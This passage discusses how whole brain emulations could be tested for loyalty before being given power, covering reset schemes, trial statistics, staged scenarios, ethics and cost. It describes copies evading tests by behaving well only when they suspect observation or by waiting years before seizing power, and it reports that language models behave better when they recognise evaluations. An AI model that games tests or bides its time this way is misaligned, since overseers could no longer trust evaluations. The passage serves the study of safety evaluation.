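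The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this kind of loyalty would have drawbacks. Evolution has already made people good at belonging to loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might reduce their mental agility. Copies that live only briefly also can't gain much skill, and there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. Operators would therefore have to choose between an emulation that keeps learning and one that stays close to the state they tested.

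In 2011 the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler scheme, which he called a toy model. Operators would upload a "Gandhi-Einstein," a scientist both brilliant and ethical, run the upload at very high speed, and give it the mission of taking over the world and making it safe. They would reset it to its original state after every hour it experienced. It could pass on only written notes to its next run, in a virtual book or library.

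The reset is meant to prevent the corruption that power might cause over time. One reader asked how anyone could know that an hour was short enough, and another answered that values have less opportunity to change in an hour than in a thousand years. That is true, but an hour is plenty of time for someone to do what they were already disposed to do, as Ruth did in only a few minutes.

Other readers saw problems with the notes. Each new copy has to read them before it can continue the work, and at 250 words a minute, 15,000 words would take the whole hour. The operators could lengthen the interval, but then the copy would have more time to change its mind about being reset. A copy that came to resent the resets could also leave its successors a plan for ending them. The library isn't reset with the brain, so the two together can still drift. If one copy in 10,000 wrote such a plan, the chance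 that at least one would do so within a subjective year is about 58 percent. Its successors might reject the plan, and the operators could read the notes too, if they could read fast enough.

### What 3,000 clean trials would establish

Suppose testers give copies n independent chances to betray their operators, and each copy does so with the same unknown probability p. The chance that nobody betrays them is

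(1 − p)ⁿ.

At 95 percent confidence, the testers can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how common an event could be when it never occurs in testing. If an emulation completes 3,000 trials without a betrayal, its rate of betrayal is probably below 0.1 percent, a more precise claim than any interview could support.

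A betrayal rate of one in a thousand is still high for an emulation that meets many temptations, because it gives a 63 percent chance of at least one betrayal in 1,000 similar situations. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the testers would need to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 trials without a betrayal.

Short trials might be affordable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo djbinder posted on LessWrong in April 2026, gives rough estimates of the cost of running an emulation. They imply about $8,000 to $40,000 per subjective hour, depending on speed, so 3,000 one-hour trials would cost between $24 million and $120 million. The emulation would run at most about five times as fast as a human, far slower than Armstrong had in mind.

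### Many copies of one evening

The rule of three requires independent trials, and copies from one saved state are not independent. If the software contains no randomness, identical copies in identical scenes will all do the same thing, so testers learn no more from 3,000 runs than from one. They can vary the scene or simulate the random noise of real neurons, but if the emulation was tired from poor sleep or brooding over a conversation when its state was saved, every copy will start that way.

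Imagine that Ruth is trustworthy on most days but would betray her operators on a bad day, when she feels exhausted or cheated. If the testers happened to save her on a good day, all 3,000 copies will pass. What counts in this case is how many different days they sample:

| Different days saved | Copies tested per day | Highest share of bad days that a clean record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 95% |
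| 30 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Running extra copies of Ruth through the same day is more useful if her behavior on a bad day is partly random. If she would betray her operators one time in ten on such a day, at least one of 30 copies would do so about 96 percent of the time. A clean record over 100 days would then put an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on her overall rate of betrayal, three times the limit the simple formula gives.

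The scan captures only one moment, so testers would have to get the other days from the emulation's later life. They could let it live through a bereavement, a triumph or a bitter dispute and save a copy after each. But they can't cheaply find out how ten years in office would change it. On djbinder's estimates, a subjective year costs at least $70 million, so 3,000 copies living a year each would cost at least $210 billion.

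A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In a comment under *Superintelligence 22*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader argued that brains are robust against problems animals usually face, such as aging and internal bleeding, but may not be robust against changes that only software makes possible. The reader suggested that a pill or two, or a tumor smaller than his toe, could completely change Gandhi's stance on pacifism. If so, operators who upgrade an emulation after testing it should repeat the tests.

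### A copy that suspects a test

People lie less when an experimenter can look up the truth, and a copy that suspects a test has a similar reason to behave. Suppose copies recognize a share r of the staged scenes and always behave well in those. Then only (1 − r)n trials reveal anything about unobserved conduct, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n).

The testers won't know what share of the 3,000 scenes the copies recognized as tests. If the copies recognized 90 percent, a clean record can only show that the rate of betrayal is below 1 percent. If they recognized 99 percent, that limit rises to about 10 percent. If they recognized every scene, the testers learn nothing from the clean record about how the copies behave when they think nobody is testing them.

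AI developers and outside evaluators already face this problem. In 2025 and 2026 they reported that language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, occasionally mention it in their written reasoning, and may behave better as a result. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. A copy of an intelligent adult that remembers volunteering for emulation would have good reason to be at least as suspicious.

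Testers could ask the copies afterward whether they had suspected anything, although a copy that hid its intentions during the test might hide its suspicions too. They could also tell half the copies that the scene is a test. If those copies behave better than the rest, being watched affects how Ruth behaves. If both groups behave equally well, either Ruth is honest when nobody is watching or the copies that weren't told had guessed it was a test.

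Looking inside the software could help distinguish these cases, but recording brain activity is much easier than understanding it. Linssen and Koene (2025) write in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that researchers can't yet generally decode what patterns of neural firing mean, though they expect decoding tools to improve enough to threaten an emulated person's privacy. Testers would have an unusual advantage in building such tools because they could compare thousands of copies told about a test with thousands that weren't. But the resulting tool might detect the memory of being told rather than a copy's private suspicion that it is being tested. Like a polygraph, it could also miss self-deception.

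Suspicion could also make an emulation safer in its real job. If it can't tell that job from 3,000 staged ones, it may conclude that any chance to seize power is almost certainly another test, which would deter it if it feared the consequences of failing. But a copy that expects to be deleted within the hour has little to fear, so the resets that limit drift would also weaken this deterrent.

### Staging real power

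Operators control everything an emulation sees and hears, so they can easily fake an expense form or an unguarded bank account. Decisive power, meaning enough power that nobody could stop or punish the emulation, is much harder to fake. A copy that took over a government would expect ministers to resign, crowds to protest and foreign leaders to call, and all of this would have to stay believable for months. djbinder expects human emulation to arrive only after AI with broadly human-level abilities, so AI actors might manage it. But an intelligent copy would still wonder why anyone had given so much power to an untested emulation.

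Without needing to tell tests from real work, a patient copy could wait through five years of apparently real work, reason that hardly anyone would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a test that long, and then act.

Testers could still learn something by raising the stakes gradually. Suppose no copies steal when they could take $1,000, one in 500 steals $1 million, and one in 50 steals $1 billion. That trend would suggest that even more copies might steal if the prize were a country. If no copy steals at any level, that is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a person whose integrity would fail only for a prize larger than the testers could convincingly offer. Even the students who faced the caged mice in Ghent half suspected that no shock would come, and that scene was far easier to stage.

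### Whether a tested emulation would be easier to trust than AI

djbinder doubts that a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system, because copying could introduce errors, the emulation would be in extraordinary circumstances, and developers can see into language models better. The memo warns that an upload might be effectively drunk or insane.

The ability to test copies gives emulations an advantage over living candidates, but not over AI models, which developers can also save, copy, reset and inspect, with much less hardware. By djbinder's estimate, the hardware for one emulation could run well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

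The best reply is that a clean record is stronger evidence of good values in an emulation than in an AI model. Developers train AI models partly on the results of tests, so a model may learn to pass them without acquiring the values they are supposed to measure. Ruth's character formed long before anyone designed a test for her copies, so their good behavior is less likely to be a product of the testing. Testers also understand human minds relatively well, which gives them a better idea of what else to expect from a copy that behaves well. This advantage shrinks if operators keep adjusting an emulation and retesting it until it passes, because they are then training it on the tests too.

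Testing also partly answers the worry about imperfect copying. Tests on the emulation examine the software that would do the job, so they can reveal scanning errors that an earlier interview with Ruth can't. Linssen and Koene recommend a large set of tests comparing an emulation with its original, but they consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They expect that leaving a biological body behind could itself change someone's personality, desires and goals, so they suggest testing immediately after the upload to separate this change from copying errors. However, early tests could miss slight errors in how the emulation learns and remembers, so it might behave normally for the first week and be a different person months later.

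This reply makes a tested emulation a reasonable candidate for trust, but it doesn't show that the emulation would be safer than an AI whose workings its developers understood well. djbinder's memo covers only the transition to advanced AI and leaves open what emulations might be good for later.

### What the tests would do to the copies

If copies of Ruth can feel, testing them 3,000 times means experimenting on 3,000 people, or on one person 3,000 times. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, suggests judging how we treat virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly.

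*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes ten ways in which making a digital mind safe could wrong it, including wrongfully destroying it, systematically deceiving it and inflicting suffering on it. The main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she needs about another million to think coherently. She becomes capable enough only at that point for the rules to require adversarial safety tests in a secure virtual world. An emulation of one person wouldn't begin as an average of thousands, but its makers would probably still have to discard many faulty versions, some of which might suffer.

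Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

Consent would help, but it conflicts with good testing. If Ruth agreed before the scan that her copies would face staged situations, the copies would remember agreeing and be suspicious. The testers could hide the plan from her, but then neither she nor the copies would have consented to it. Making a scene more convincing also means deceiving the copy more thoroughly, and a convincing test of how Ruth would treat a helpless enemy might leave her copy believing it had done something terrible.

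Deleting a copy after an hour may not be as bad as killing a person. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths," in which an emulation loses only its memories since the last backup. Shulman suggests that on some views of personal identity, this would be no worse than waking up after a night out with no memory of it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. In a 2009 survey, somewhat more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that she does, and slightly fewer thought she dies. But a deleted test copy has no successor who remembers its last hour, and the survey, as Shulman notes, asked about someone's successor and not about copies existing side by side.

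Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* that for minds with backups, death would be a matter of degree. Deleting the copies after 3,000 one-hour tests would erase a total of 125 days of experience, while deleting them after 3,000 one-year tests would erase 3,000 years, along with friendships and plans the copies had made. The long tests that best reveal drift would therefore be the hardest to justify. Storing the copies instead would at least allow someone to restart them later.

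Shulman's answer is to choose people who accept deletion, but this limits the candidates to people with unusual views about survival or an unusual willingness to sacrifice themselves, and they may not be the most honest. A candidate might also sincerely say in an interview that she accepts deletion, then find that she doesn't once she is a copy with ten minutes left.

### The scan comes first

Tests on copies can't help decide whether to scan a particular person, because no copies exist until the scan has destroyed her brain. djbinder thinks physical limits probably rule out scanning a living brain in enough detail. If Ruth's copies turned out to be dangerous, the testers could refuse to give them power, but they couldn't undo the scan that killed her.

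Testers could scan many people and choose among the emulations. Volunteers might agree to be scanned after a natural death, which avoids killing anyone for a test, though aging or illness may already have changed their brains. According to djbinder, scanning one brain would cost roughly $4 billion with equipment better suited to the job than today's, so scanning 100 candidates would cost about $400 billion. The 99 rejected emulations would also be people in some sense, and running each of them at human speed would cost about $350 million a year.

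Most of the selection would therefore still have to be by interview, since only a few candidates could have their copies tested. The testers would also be under pressure to approve those few. If making one emulation had taken $4 billion and perhaps killed a volunteer, they might be tempted to explain away two betrayals in 3,000 trials.
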